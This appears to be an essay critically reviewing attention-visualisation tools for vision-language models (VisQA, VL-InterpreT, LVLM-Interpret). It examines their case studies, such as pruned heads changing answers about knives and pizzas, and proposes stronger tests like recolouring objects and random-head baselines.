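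Some visual explanations do seem to help. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about documents and marks its evidence on the page. These explanations let participants reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and when the model was right, participants could often work out the answer from the explanation alone. A person can check this kind of evidence by reading the marked text against the question, but there is no comparable way to check an attention weight between a word and an image region.

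### The shorts

The experts' comments in the sessions are more informative than their scores, because the developers followed up several of them by pruning heads.

One of the six questions was "Is the person wearing shorts?" The model correctly answered yes, which is a rare answer for this kind of question. The experts found a match between objects and words in the first image-to-text layer, where each detected object attends to the words of the question. In one head, the box labelled "shorts" attended strongly to the word "shorts", while boxes labelled "woman", "shirt", "shoe" and "leg" attended to "person".

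All six experts concluded that the model had found the objects it needed. Having seen similar matches in other pairs, they suggested that the model might generally identify the objects the question is about in this layer. One expert predicted that without a good match here, the model could hardly recover and might exploit dataset biases instead.

Jaunet and colleagues tested the idea by pruning all four heads in the layer. Attention in the following text-to-image layers became less focused, in some cases almost uniform, and the model's answer changed from yes to no.

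So the layer matters for this answer. The evidence for the prediction about bias is weaker. "No" fits the prediction because it is the most frequent answer to such questions, but it is also the only sensible alternative to "yes", so any damage large enough to change the answer would probably have produced it. An open question with many possible answers would be a better test, because the model could then change its answer without choosing the most frequent one.

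The pruning also removed everything else the four heads do. The developers could have tested whether the answer depends on this layer in particular by pruning the four heads of another image-to-text layer for comparison. They could have tested whether it depends on the match by evening out the weights of the "shorts" box alone.

The case is also relevant to the pruning experiment by Kervadec and colleagues, where the text and table are inconsistent about how much the oracle depends on its image-to-text heads. In the transferred model, which started from the oracle's weights, pruning only four of these 20 heads changed an answer. One question can't establish which is right, but the result fits the large loss in the table better than it fits the text.

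### Knives and pizzas

Another question was "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" The picture contained no knife, and none had been detected, but the model answered yes.

The developers then asked about the knives alone, and the model correctly answered no. It also answered no when they swapped the two words to ask about pizzas and knives. They concluded that the model ignores the first of two things joined by "and". That would explain all three answers, because the model would be checking only for pizzas in the original question and only for knives in the other two.

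They next used VisQA's filter to find the heads in which each word of the question stood out. "And" received little or no attention in the heads that link words to words, but "both" received strongly focused attention in 19 of those heads, spread over most of the layers. Pruning those 19 heads made the model answer "no" in either order.

This is the only case in which Jaunet and colleagues tested the idea on more data. Their evaluation set has 34 questions containing the word "and". They report percentages, which are converted below to the nearest whole number of questions.

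| Order of the two words | Correct with all heads | Correct with 19 heads pruned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% (21 questions) | 76% (26 questions) | +5 |
| Swapped | 64% (22 questions) | 74% (25 questions) | +3 |

Jaunet and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 10% in the worst case, the difference between 74% and 64%. In that case the model gets three more questions right.

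Even the larger gain of five questions could be luck. In the most favourable case, pruning corrected five answers and spoiled none. If each changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. If pruning instead corrected eight answers and spoiled three, also a net gain of five, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five.

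The knife question is presumably one of the 34, and it shouldn't count, because the developers chose the heads by looking at it. That leaves a net gain of four. The choice of heads also depends on the word "both", and Jaunet and colleagues don't report how many of the 34 questions contain it. A question such as "Are the shirt and the hat red?" has no "both" for these heads to attend to.

The accuracy figures are also weak evidence for or against the claim that the model ignores the first word. If it did, swapping the words would change the answer whenever only one of the two things they name is in the picture. Some answers would become right and others wrong, so overall accuracy could stay almost the same, as it did here. But accuracy would also stay the same if word order made no difference. Telling these cases apart requires comparing each question's answers before and after the swap.

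A simpler explanation for the gain is that pruning may just make the model answer "no" more often. That would correct its answer about the missing knife and any similar mistakes, whatever the heads do with the word "both". It would also make the model wrong more often when both things are present, which would be easy to check.

The most important omission is a comparison with pruning 19 other heads. The developers pruned about a third of the model's 56 word-to-word heads, and perhaps pruning any third would affect these questions similarly. Kervadec and colleagues provide some evidence against this, since randomly pruning heads in the oracle soon hurt its accuracy on "and" questions. If the transferred model behaves similarly, an improvement after pruning 19 heads would be unusual and would support the developers' choice. But that experiment used a different model and a different mix of heads,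 so it can't replace a direct comparison.

### A better test of the 19 heads

A better test would fix the list of 19 heads after the knife question and then use only new questions. GQA's object annotations would make it easy to generate questions of the form "Are there both X and Y?" in four equal groups: both things present, only the first, only the second, and neither. Each question would appear twice, once with X first and once with Y first.

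If the model ignores the first word, it should make most of its mistakes when only the second thing is present. Swapping the words should then shift the mistakes to cases where only the other thing is present. If the 19 heads cause the problem, pruning them should correct those mistakes without making the model miss cases where both things are present.

The comparison would use a few hundred random sets of 19 word-to-word heads from the same layers as the original set. Pruning the original set should improve accuracy more than pruning at least 95% of the random sets. A stricter comparison would draw only heads about as focused as the original ones, since pruning changes a focused head the most.

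If pruning corrects 20% of the answers and spoils 6%, the same 14-point gain as before, a test with about 100 questions would detect the improvement roughly four times out of five. It would also help to test the pruned model on questions without "and". If its accuracy rises there too, the heads may be harmful in general, and if it falls sharply, the heads are useful for those questions.

### The missing hair dryer

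In the third case, the question was "What is the woman holding?" The model answered "remote-control", but the correct answer was a hair dryer. The experts noticed that the detector had provided no box for the hair dryer, much as it had missed the knife.

In most text-to-image heads, "holding" had its largest weights on boxes labelled "hands", where a held object is likely to be. But "holding" and "woman" were also associated with boxes labelled "television" and "knob", in early text-to-image layers and in an object-to-object head. A television and a knob might well suggest a remote control, so Jaunet and colleagues suspected that these heads steered the model towards its answer. When they pruned the heads, the answer changed to "cell phone", a more frequent answer in the dataset.

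They write that this confirms their suspicion. The result shows that the heads affect the answer, but not that the television and the knob are responsible, as the explanation requires, because pruning a head changes how it treats every box. A more direct test would delete those two boxes from the input and leave the heads alone. If the model still answers "remote-control", the explanation is wrong.

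The answer could also have come from the box around the hand, which probably includes part of the hair dryer. Seen only in part, an object in someone's hand could resemble a remote control or a phone. The box labelled "knob" might also show part of the hair dryer, just as the "handle" boxes showed parts of the knife. If so, attention to that box would be helpful even though its label is misleading.

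The case also shows how unclear the notion of bias is. Jaunet and colleagues first call "remote-control" a frequent answer, which might suggest that the model exploited a bias, and then point out that it isn't among the ten most common answers to this question. An answer can be frequent without being in the top ten. If the question has more than 50 different answers in the dataset, the most frequent 20% include more than ten, so their rule could still count the mistake as biased.

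One expert noticed that the heads also showed strong associations for the token at the start of the question, the word "is", the question mark and the separator at the end. The expert took this to mean that the model had correctly transferred the context of the question. This is reasonable for the start token, because the model predicts its answer from that token. But each token's attention weights sum to one, so even the question mark can show a strong association without carrying any context. The expert's reading would need evidence that the same tokens attend elsewhere when the question is about something else, such as the colour of the wall.

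### What the experts found useful and confusing

The experts liked VisQA overall and called it "well designed" and "complete", though two of the six felt overwhelmed at first. All six considered the attention matrix and its interactions the most useful part. They said that filtering the heads by a word or an object sped up the analysis.

Four of the six experts named the panel of head statistics as the least useful feature because it was hard to understand. The other two used it to check whether a head was behaving unusually. It is unfortunate that most found the panel difficult, because it is the part of the display that compares one question with the rest of the dataset. The experts preferred the matrix, which shows a single case vividly but doesn't show how typical it is.

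The experts wanted to jump from one case to others with the same question, a similar picture, or a similar pattern of attention in a chosen head, to see whether a behaviour repeats. They also found it hard to tell how much a head influences the answer, and proposed drawing influential heads larger. Jaunet and colleagues suggest estimating that influence from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the head's attention changed slightly.

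Jaunet and colleagues write of such sessions that "hypotheses drawn from single instances cannot be confirmed or denied". They see VisQA as a source of clues, often unexpected, for statistical tests outside the tool. Of the three cases, only the knives and pizzas led them to test a clue on other questions.

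## VL-InterpreT and attention over image patches

VL-InterpreT displays attention in KD-VLP, a model that takes no detected objects as input and has a token for every part of the picture. VisQA, by contrast, could not show attention to the knife or the hair dryer as whole objects, because the detector had missed them. Five of VL-InterpreT's seven developers had also worked on KD-VLP. Aflalo and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that KD-VLP links words to the right parts of a picture, and to explain why it got the colours of a dress and some olives wrong.

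VisQA came before VL-InterpreT, although the VL-InterpreT paper calls its tool the first interactive one of its kind. Jaunet and colleagues published the VisQA paper and an online prototype in April 2021, and VL-InterpreT appeared at a conference in June 2022.

### From labelled boxes to patches

*KD-VLP* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the detector for several reasons, including that it recognises only a fixed list of categories and gives the model no information about anything outside the boxes. KD-VLP instead uses a convolutional network to turn the image into a grid of vectors. At the image size used in training, this produces roughly 250 tokens, each representing a square of 64×64 pixels. The network computes each vector from a much wider area than its square, so a token at the edge of a dress also contains information about whatever is next to the dress.

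In VisQA, the association between a word and an object is a single number, such as the weight between "knife" and a box labelled "handle". When the image is divided into patches, that association is spread across several of them, and the user has to recognise the object from the shape they form in the heatmap. An object that covers 30 patches can receive 60% of a word's attention with only 2% on each patch. A single background patch with 5% would be the brightest spot in the heatmap, even though the object receives 12 times as much attention in total.

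Image patches have no labels, so no object detector can mislabel a fork as a knife. But users also can't search for all the attention heads that link "knife" to a handle, and counting associations across many pictures requires object outlines from another source.

### What the tool displays

Aflalo and colleagues saved the attention weights and hidden states (the tokens' vectors after each layer) for 100 examples, so users can browse them without running the model. A later version also runs the model live on the user's own pictures and text.

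A summary plot shows one statistic, such as average attention, for every head in every layer. KD-VLP has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its plot shows 144 values. The user chooses one of the four blocks of the attention map, such as text to image, and then a head. Selecting a word or an image patch produces heatmaps for it over the words and the image.

An animation steps through the sentence and redraws the image heatmap for each word. In a post for Intel, Vasudev Lal, one of the tool's developers, shows a scene with horses and a person standing on a golden ball. The bright area is on the horses at the start of the sentence and moves to the person at the word "someone". Unlike a single heatmap, the animation shows which patches stay bright for every word, and those patches probably have little to do with any of the words.

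The same post shows how attention from the word "ball" to the image changes across layers, averaged over the heads. This attention is spread across the picture in early layers and concentrates on the ball in later ones.

A head with a high average in the summary plot may not matter for the answer. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, ranked the heads of PaliGemma by their average attention to image tokens and suppressed the highest ones. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 68% to 72% with 5 or 10 heads suppressed, and was back at 68% with 20. Most of their experiments used only 100 to 200 images, so the rise may well be chance, but there was no sign of the drop one would expect if these heads were essential. Captioning did get worse, with the share of correct captions falling from 83% to 66% when 20 heads were suppressed.

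The tool's direction labels are also confusing. Aflalo and colleagues say they analyze "language-to-vision" attention for the dress and the olives, but the caption of the same heatmaps calls it "vision-to-language". The Intel post first describes the patches of a column as attending to the phrase "a large column", but then describes those patches as contributing to the phrase's new vector, which would mean that the phrase attends to the patches.

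How to read the colours depends on whether the word or the patches supply the queries. If the word supplies the query, all the patches share one row of the attention map, so their weights can't add up to more than 1. If the patches supply the queries, each patch's weight comes from a different row, so all the patches can be bright at once. The heatmap then shows which patches receive information from the word, but the user probably wants to know where the word gets its information.

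### Comparing a heatmap with a person's outline

Aflalo and colleagues also added a custom metric that doesn't depend on a user's visual judgment. They applied it to Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a set of multiple-choice questions about film scenes in which tags in the text refer to particular people. For each person, they had a segmentation mask, which marks that person's pixels.

The metric takes one head's heatmap for a person's tag and brings it to the same resolution as the mask. It then ranks the positions by attention, ranks them again by the mask, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. This is Spearman's correlation:

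$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(R_a,R_m)}{\sigma(R_a)\,\sigma(R_m)}$$

Here $R_a$ and $R_m$ are the ranks by attention and by mask, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Positions with equal values share the average of their ranks. Suppose a picture has only six patches and the person covers two of them:

| Patch | Attention weight | Attention rank | In the mask? | Mask rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
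| A | 0.30 | 6 | Yes | 5.5 |
| B | 0.20 | 5 | Yes | 5.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 4 | No | 2.5 |
| D | 0.08 | 3 | No | 2.5 |
| E | 0.05 | 2 | No | 2.5 |
| F | 0.02 | 1 | No | 2.5 |

The correlation is 0.83. Both of the person's patches outrank all the others, but the correlation is below 1 because the mask has only two values and the attention weights have six. On a large grid where no two weights are equal, the highest possible correlation for a person who covers a share $p$ of the picture is $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. This is 0.87 for a person who fills half the picture and 0.52 for one who fills a tenth.

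In KD-VLP, the layer averages were below 0.1 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the middle and late ones. Head (8, 9), numbered by layer and then head, also stood out on the metric as worth closer inspection. Given the ceiling, an average above 0.5 is a better match than the number alone suggests, and the difference from the early layers is substantial.

It is less clear what the model has learned. Liu and colleagues prepared KD-VLP for VCR by replacing the references to people in the questions with the locations of their bounding boxes. They also added a training task that ties each person's tag to that person's position in the image. An attention head could therefore match the coordinates in the text to the coordinates of the patches without recognising anyone. Computing the correlation only over patches inside the box would help test this. If the person's patches still rank above the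 background there, the model has located the person more precisely than the box does. Another test is to enter the wrong box and see whether the heatmap highlights that box or the person.

The correlation also needs a baseline. Film scenes often have people near the centre, so a heatmap that is always bright in the middle would score above zero. Comparing each heatmap with a mask from a different scene would measure this effect. A head might also highlight every person in the picture regardless of the word. Comparing its heatmap with the masks of other people in the same scene would reveal this.

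Because the metric uses only ranks, it ignores the amount of attention. Dividing every weight in the table by 100 leaves the correlation at 0.83, although the head would then put just 0.5% of its attention on the person. The metric also can't show whether the answer depends on the head, which would require a pruning test like VisQA's.

### The girl and the plants

One of the VCR examples shows a girl in a garden. When Aflalo and colleagues selected the girl's token and then the word "plants", the heatmaps highlighted the matching parts of the picture. They also selected an image patch showing some of the plants. The text attention to this patch came mainly from "plants" and the special token that summarises the input. Most patches showing plants also attended to it.

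VL-InterpreT takes this as evidence of a unified concept of "plants" that covers both words and images. The link between the word and the patches supports this claim, but the links among the patches add little. Patches of leaves look alike, and a model could connect them by colour and texture without having any concept that also applies to the word. A picture with a green carpet next to the plants would be more informative. If the leaf patches attend to the carpet as strongly as to each other, the head is matching appearance.

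The tool also plots hidden states, using t-SNE to place the words and patches of an example on a plane. Words appear in red and patches in blue, and the user can switch between layers. Clicking on a word marks the closest patch among all the saved examples. For "plants" in layer 11, the closest patch came from a different film scene and also showed plants.

A match across scenes is better evidence than a match within one, because it can't come from the two tokens exchanging information. But KD-VLP's training aimed at almost exactly this result. During training, a separate detector supplied objects and their names, and a text-only model measured how similar each phrase in the caption was to each name. Liu and colleagues then trained KD-VLP to reproduce these similarities in its own final-layer vectors:

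$$L_{\mathrm{PRA}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{z\in P}D_{KL}\left(\hat{\alpha}_z\,\|\,\alpha_z\right)$$

For each phrase $z$ in the set of phrases $P$, $\hat{\alpha}_z$ is the softmax of the cosine similarities between the phrase's vector and the vectors of the image regions. $\alpha_z$ is the softmax of the similarities between the phrase and the objects' names. The loss $L_{\mathrm{PRA}}$ falls as the two distributions become more alike, so training moves the vector for "plants" towards the vectors of regions that the detector labels as plants. The nearest-patch result suggests that this training carried over to new scenes, at least for one word late in the network, but it doesn't suggest that such closeness emerges without this training.

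Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for that in *LatentLens*. They trained small adapters between existing vision encoders and language models on image captions alone, with no objective that matched phrases to regions. They then compared each image token with the vectors of words in about 3 million captions and asked GPT-5 whether any of the five closest words fitted the picture. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers they studied, at least one word fitted for 68% of image tokens, compared with 32% when they used the language model's input vectors for single words.

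The 68% overstates how often the words matched the right location, because the judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether these matches affect a model's answers. They did find that image tokens that had just entered the language model were often closest to word vectors from layers 8 to 16. VL-InterpreT's method of looking at one layer at a time could therefore miss a match when the plot shows only an early layer.

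The t-SNE plot itself needs to be read even more carefully. In another example from the Intel post, the words describing a researcher beside a poster lie close to the patches that show the researcher, and the rest of the image lies further away. The closeness of the words and patches is more reliable than their distance from the rest of the image, since t-SNE doesn't preserve distances between groups. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which t-SNE draws two clear clusters from points that are all almost equally far apart. A user who sees a cluster of words and patches should check the distances between the original vectors.

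### The maroon dress and the olives

The most ambitious use of VL-InterpreT is to explain wrong answers. Aflalo and colleagues took their examples from WebQA (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark designed to resemble a web search. A system selects relevant texts or images from a collection, then answers in a full sentence. Each image comes with a short text description. In the system Aflalo and colleagues studied, KD-VLP selected the sources, and a separate decoder wrote the answer from KD-VLP's output.

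They displayed head (11, 5) for six questions, four of which the model answered correctly. For a question about pillars, the heatmap highlighted the columns in the picture. For a question about the colour of a flower's centre, it highlighted the centre, and the model correctly answered yellow.

In the first failure, the question was about the colour of someone's attire. The dress was maroon, but the model answered "white", and the heatmap highlighted white feathers. In the second, the model called some olives "yellow", and the heatmap highlighted a yellow vegetable in the same dish. Aflalo and colleagues conclude that the model attended to the wrong object and gave its colour.

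This reading explains why each wrong answer matches the colour of the highlighted region. But the researchers didn't test it by changing the pictures or the attention weights, and other explanations also fit the heatmaps.

The model may have guessed from the question. White is a common colour for clothes, and the feathers may be bright in the heatmap for unrelated reasons. WebQA's baseline model seemed to barely use the images. On colour questions it scored 3.9 out of 100 with the question alone and 2.8 with the correct images, while people scored 95.8. Chang and colleagues designed the test so that the most common colours in training were not the most common correct answers, which penalises this kind of guessing. The baseline also misidentified a wreath of flowers on a sculpted bust as a helmet. KD-VLP is a different model and may have used the images better.

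Guessing explains the answer about the olives less well, since olives are usually green or black. It could still explain that answer if the model tended to say "yellow" to colour questions in general. The correct answer about the flower is no evidence against this tendency, which would have produced the same answer.

The colour could also have come from the words in the image's description, or from another source the model had selected. A heatmap over one image would not show this.

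The model may instead have found the dress but got its colour wrong. The convolutional network mixes information from neighbouring areas, so the dress tokens could already contain some of the feathers' white. Something similar can happen later in the network. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that processing image tokens inside the language model can make its colour judgements depend too much on the background. They studied newer VLMs, so their finding only makes this explanation plausible for KD-VLP.

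Three changes to the input would distinguish between these accounts. The first is to recolour the feathers blue and ask the question again. The second is to delete the description and any other text sources. The third is to run the convolutional network on both the original and edited pictures, then replace only the original's dress tokens with those from the edited picture.

| Explanation | Blue feathers | No text sources | Dress tokens from the edited picture |
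|---|---|---|---|
| The model reports the feathers' colour | "Blue" | "White" | "White" |
| It guesses from the question | "White" | "White" | "White" |
| It takes the colour from a text | "White" | Probably changes | "White" |
| The feathers' colour has leaked into the dress tokens | Probably "blue" | "White" | Probably "blue" |

The third change detects mixing only in the convolutional network. Testing for mixing inside the transformer would require making the same replacement in a later layer. The explanations could also be true together, in which case the answers might change only some of the time.

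Researchers now routinely make this kind of image edit. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured 575 everyday objects inside their segmentation masks, for example turning a red strawberry blue. Their method shifts the hue and keeps the texture and shading. It would work for the yellow vegetable, but the feathers would need added colour because pure white has no hue to shift.

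Their results also make pure guessing a less likely explanation for newer models. Three VLMs answered questions like "What color is this strawberry?" correctly for 82% to 84% of the recoloured objects, slightly less than for the originals. When the question was about most strawberries, the recoloured picture misled them, and accuracy fell from at least 84% to between 38% and 47%. But each object appeared alone on a white background, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model chooses between a dress and the feathers beside it.

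Another check takes even less work because it needs no editing. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs questions about what colour an object is "here" with questions about what colour it is "usually". If KD-VLP also answered "yellow" when asked, without a picture, what colour olives usually are, its mistake could be explained without the vegetable. Users could try such variations in the live version of VL-InterpreT, which lets them change both the text and the image.

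Two failures are too few to show how often a misplaced heatmap accompanies a wrong answer. A fair count over the 228 colour questions in WebQA's test set would include those the model answers correctly. If the head highlights the wrong object just as often for correct answers, its attention to the feathers doesn't explain the model's error. Aflalo and colleagues' explanation would have good support if recolouring the highlighted object usually changed the answer and recolouring another object of similar size usually didn't.

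## LVLM-Interpret and answers about a truck and a shirt

Recolouring the feathers would have tested whether KD-VLP took the colour of the dress from them. LVLM-Interpret, a later tool that several of the same developers built for decoder VLMs, has a simple image editor for such experiments. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues used the tool to study answers from the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5. The model's answer about the door of a garbage truck changed with the wording of the question, while its answer about the colour of a man's shirt changed with the picture.

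LVLM-Interpret looks like an ordinary chatbot. The user uploads a picture, optionally paints over part of it, and types a question. The tool stores the attention weights while the model generates its answer, then offers three displays. The first shows the raw attention between selected words and image patches, for any head and layer. The second is a relevancy map, a heatmap for one word of the answer that combines gradients with attention from many heads and layers. The third is a causal graph, which shows a small set of patches that the word may depend on.

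### Computing a relevancy map

The relevancy method comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. It starts from the score the model gives to a particular output, such as the word "yellow". It multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of that score with respect to the weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads of the layer:

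$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A_h\odot A_h\right)^{+}$$

Here $A_h$ is the attention map of head $h$, $\nabla A_h$ contains the gradients, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $H$ is the number of heads.

The gradient fixes one of the problems with raw weights. A head's output for token $i$ is $y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$, so the gradient of the answer's score $z$ with respect to one weight is

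$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=\frac{\partial z}{\partial y_i}\cdot v_j$$

Because this product includes the value vector $v_j$, a token with a large weight still gets a low relevancy if its value vector is very short or has no bearing on this particular answer.

The method then has to combine the layers. It keeps a table $R$ of how relevant each token is to each other token, starting with 1 for every token's relevancy to itself and 0 everywhere else. Each layer updates the table:

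$$R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}R$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, an image patch and a word, and the model predicts its answer from the word. The first layer has two heads:

| | Patch | Word itself |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, weight × gradient | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Head 2, weight × gradient | 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30, set to 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The plain average of the weights would give the patch 0.7 and the word 0.3. If we assume for simplicity that the patch's own row adds nothing, the word's row in $R$ goes from (0, 1) to (0.20, 1.15).

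In the second layer, let the averages be 0.10 for the patch and 0.30 for the word. The patch gains 0.10 directly. It also gains 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 because the word already contains information from the patch, bringing its final relevancy to 0.36. The word's own relevancy is 1.495, but this includes its starting value of 1, which a comparison between text and image should leave out.

This one update rule is enough for a decoder such as LLaVA, but Chefer and colleagues add others for the cross-modal layers in LXMERT.

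Setting the negative products to zero removes evidence against the answer from the relevancy map. In the example, the second head's attention to the patch counts against the answer, but the map doesn't show this. To find out whether anything in the picture counts against "open", a user would have to compute a separate map for "closed".

### Testing the maps by removing tokens

A map is faithful if it marks what the model's output depends on. Chefer and colleagues tested this on LXMERT with 10,000 questions from a VQA dataset. They removed the image tokens step by step and measured the model's accuracy as they went. If a map ranks the tokens well, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. The table gives the area under each accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy during removal.

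| Ranking of image tokens | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevancy map | 63.2 | 51.1 | 12.1 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 61.3 | 54.2 | 7.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.1 | 59.2 | 0.9 |

A random ranking would have a difference of about zero, so raw attention contained information about which objects mattered, and Grad-CAM contained almost none. The relevancy map did better than both, and its lead was much larger for the words of the question, where its difference was 27.1 and raw attention's was 5.8.

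The comparison tested only the last layer of raw attention, which is a little unfair because a VisQA user can search all the layers. Still, it was good evidence for relevancy maps on LXMERT, with its 36 labelled objects.

It is less clear that the maps work as well on LLaVA-1.5, and the two available tests disagree. In the first, the tool's own developers (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024, *FastRM*) asked the model for answers of at most two words and masked image patches in order of relevancy. Accuracy fell faster than with random masking or Grad-CAM's ranking.

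The second test is less favourable. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) let the model answer freely and tracked the probability of the words that depended on the image. They blurred regions in the order given by each heatmap (deletion) and, separately, restored them from a fully blurred image (insertion). The method they label T-MM appears to be the one from Chefer and colleagues. On MMVP, the benchmark that supplied the truck and the shirt, it did worse than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.778 against 0.679 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.418 against 0.441 on insertion, where higher is better.

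Xing and colleagues' own method reached 0.366 and 0.811, as expected, because it searches directly for the mask that scores best on deletion and restoration. But this advantage doesn't explain why the relevancy map scored worse than Grad-CAM. The reason might be the length of the answers, or the difference between masking patches and blurring them. Until someone runs both tests under the same conditions, I would treat a relevancy map of LLaVA-1.5 as a rough suggestion.

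The maps are also slow to compute for an interactive tool. In the FastRM experiments, they took about 15 seconds for a 10-token answer and 14 minutes for a 100-token answer. FastRM is a small network that learns to predict the relevancy map from the model's last layer. It takes 0.35 seconds for 100 tokens, but its maps were slightly less accurate than the originals in the masking test.

### The truck's door

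Ben Melech Stan and colleagues asked LLaVA about the same photograph of a garbage truck with two differently phrased questions. Depending on the phrasing, LLaVA answered that yes, the door was open, or that yes, it was closed. The researchers then computed relevancy for the words "open" and "closed" in the two answers. For both words, relevancy was higher for the text than for the image, and they concluded that the model seemed to prioritize the text over the image.

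The contradiction shows, even without a heatmap, that the wording decided the answer. The relevancy scores are supposed to explain why, but "open" is a poor word to examine. Once the model has written "Yes, the door is", the answer is already settled, and the next word mostly repeats the question. "Open" would probably have a high text relevancy even if the model had correctly identified the door's state from the image. The map for "yes" is more informative.

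Xing and colleagues provide a way to find such words. They compare the probability of each word in the answer given the real image with its probability given a fully blurred one:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t=\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},I,Q)-\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},\tilde{I},Q)$$

Here $a_t$ is the word, $a_{<t}$ the words before it, $Q$ the question, $I$ the image and $\tilde{I}$ its blurred version. Words that the model can predict from grammar or context alone have a value near zero, and a heatmap for them shows little about how the model used the picture.

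The result also depends on whether the tool adds or averages the relevancy scores. A question has perhaps ten words, while LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 tokens. If each image token had a relevancy of 0.001 and each word 0.02, the image would have the higher total (0.58 against 0.20), but the text's average would be 20 times higher. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues don't specify in their description which comparison they made.

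Even if the text did dominate, the reason may be that the image tokens didn't contain whether the door was open. MMVP consists of questions about images that the vision encoder CLIP has trouble telling apart, and LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder. If so, the model could rely only on the question, much as the first VisQA model had no proper token for the knife. The remedy would then be a better encoder, and training the language model to rely more on the image would achieve little.

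A user could distinguish between these explanations by showing LLaVA a similar truck with the door in the other position. If the probability of "yes" doesn't change, the user could then check whether the image tokens differ between the two pictures. If they differ, the language model isn't using the information.

The truck example is probably not unusual. On the MMVP benchmark, Xing and colleagues found that blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% for about a quarter of the questions and by more than 70% for 58% of the questions. So most of the model's answers on this benchmark depend heavily on the image, though they may still be wrong.

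### The shirt

LLaVA correctly identified the man's shirt as yellow. When Ben Melech Stan and colleagues painted the shirt purple and green in the image editor, the answers changed to match. Rephrasing the question for the original picture didn't change the answer. The colour words had higher relevancy scores for the image than for the text.

The edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps. They changed only the shirt, and the answer changed to match, so the answer depended on that part of the picture and wasn't a guess from the question or from typical shirt colours. This conclusion holds even if the tool's relevancy maps are wrong.

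Changing the shirt's colour doesn't show which patches or attention heads carried the colour information, or whether the model needed the whole shirt or only a corner of it. It also doesn't show that other regions were irrelevant. Painting the wall purple and leaving the shirt yellow would test whether the wall matters, and would identify a model that reports the most striking colour anywhere in the picture.

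Ben Melech Stan and colleagues conclude from the two cases that rephrasing sways the model more easily when relevancy is mostly on the text. But the form of the question could produce both the difference in relevancy and the difference in stability. The model can't copy "yellow" from "What color is the man's shirt?", whereas its answers about the truck repeat a word that a question about the door would normally contain. To make the cases more comparable, a user could ask "Is the man's shirt purple?" about the yellow shirt and "Is the door open or closed?" about the truck.

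Two examples also can't establish that text relevancy is related to an answer's stability. If the two were unrelated, the unstable answer would still have the higher text relevancy half the time, and the developers chose these examples to illustrate the tool. MMVP has 300 questions, which is enough for a proper test. One could phrase each question in two opposite ways, record whether the answers contradict each other, and check whether text relevancy predicts the contradictions better than the blurring test does.

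### A causal graph for the word "yellow"

The third display is meant to identify the patches that, if masked, would make the model name a different colour. It uses CLEANN, a method from *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023).

For "yellow", the tool first takes the 50 image tokens with the highest attention weights. These become the nodes of a graph, together with the word itself. CLEANN then computes a correlation for every pair of tokens from the attention map $A$ of the last layer:

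$$C=AA^{\top},\qquad \rho_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}}{\sqrt{C_{ii}C_{jj}}}$$

Next, the algorithm checks whether two tokens are still correlated after controlling for other tokens. Suppose "yellow" has a correlation of 0.8 with patch A and 0.4 with patch B, and the two patches have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, patch A fully accounts for the link between "yellow" and patch B, so the algorithm removes that link. Patch B can then influence the word only through patch A. This improves on raw attention, which would mark both patches.

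Finally, the method arranges the remaining links as a tree with "yellow" at its root and searches outwards for a small set of tokens that explains the word. In LVLM-Interpret, the user can widen or narrow the search.

The graph has a causal meaning only under strong assumptions. Rohekar and colleagues treat each token as a variable equal to a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise. They assume that a token is independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are known, and that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph rather than a coincidence. They also assume that the last layer's vector for each token uniquely represents that token. BERT's training encourages this, because BERT predicts hidden words from the vectors at their own positions. LLaVA learns to predict the next word and never has to predict an image patch,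 so there is little reason to expect the assumption to hold for its image tokens.

The correlation is also easy to misread. $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two rows of the attention map, so two patches count as correlated when they attend to the same tokens. If every token put 0.9 of its weight on one attention sink and the rest on a different token for each row, any two rows would have a correlation of about 0.99. Accounting for the sink would remove this effect, but the graph for "yellow" has no node for a sink among the text tokens. The method allows for hidden common causes, but a link caused by the sink would give the user no information about the shirt.

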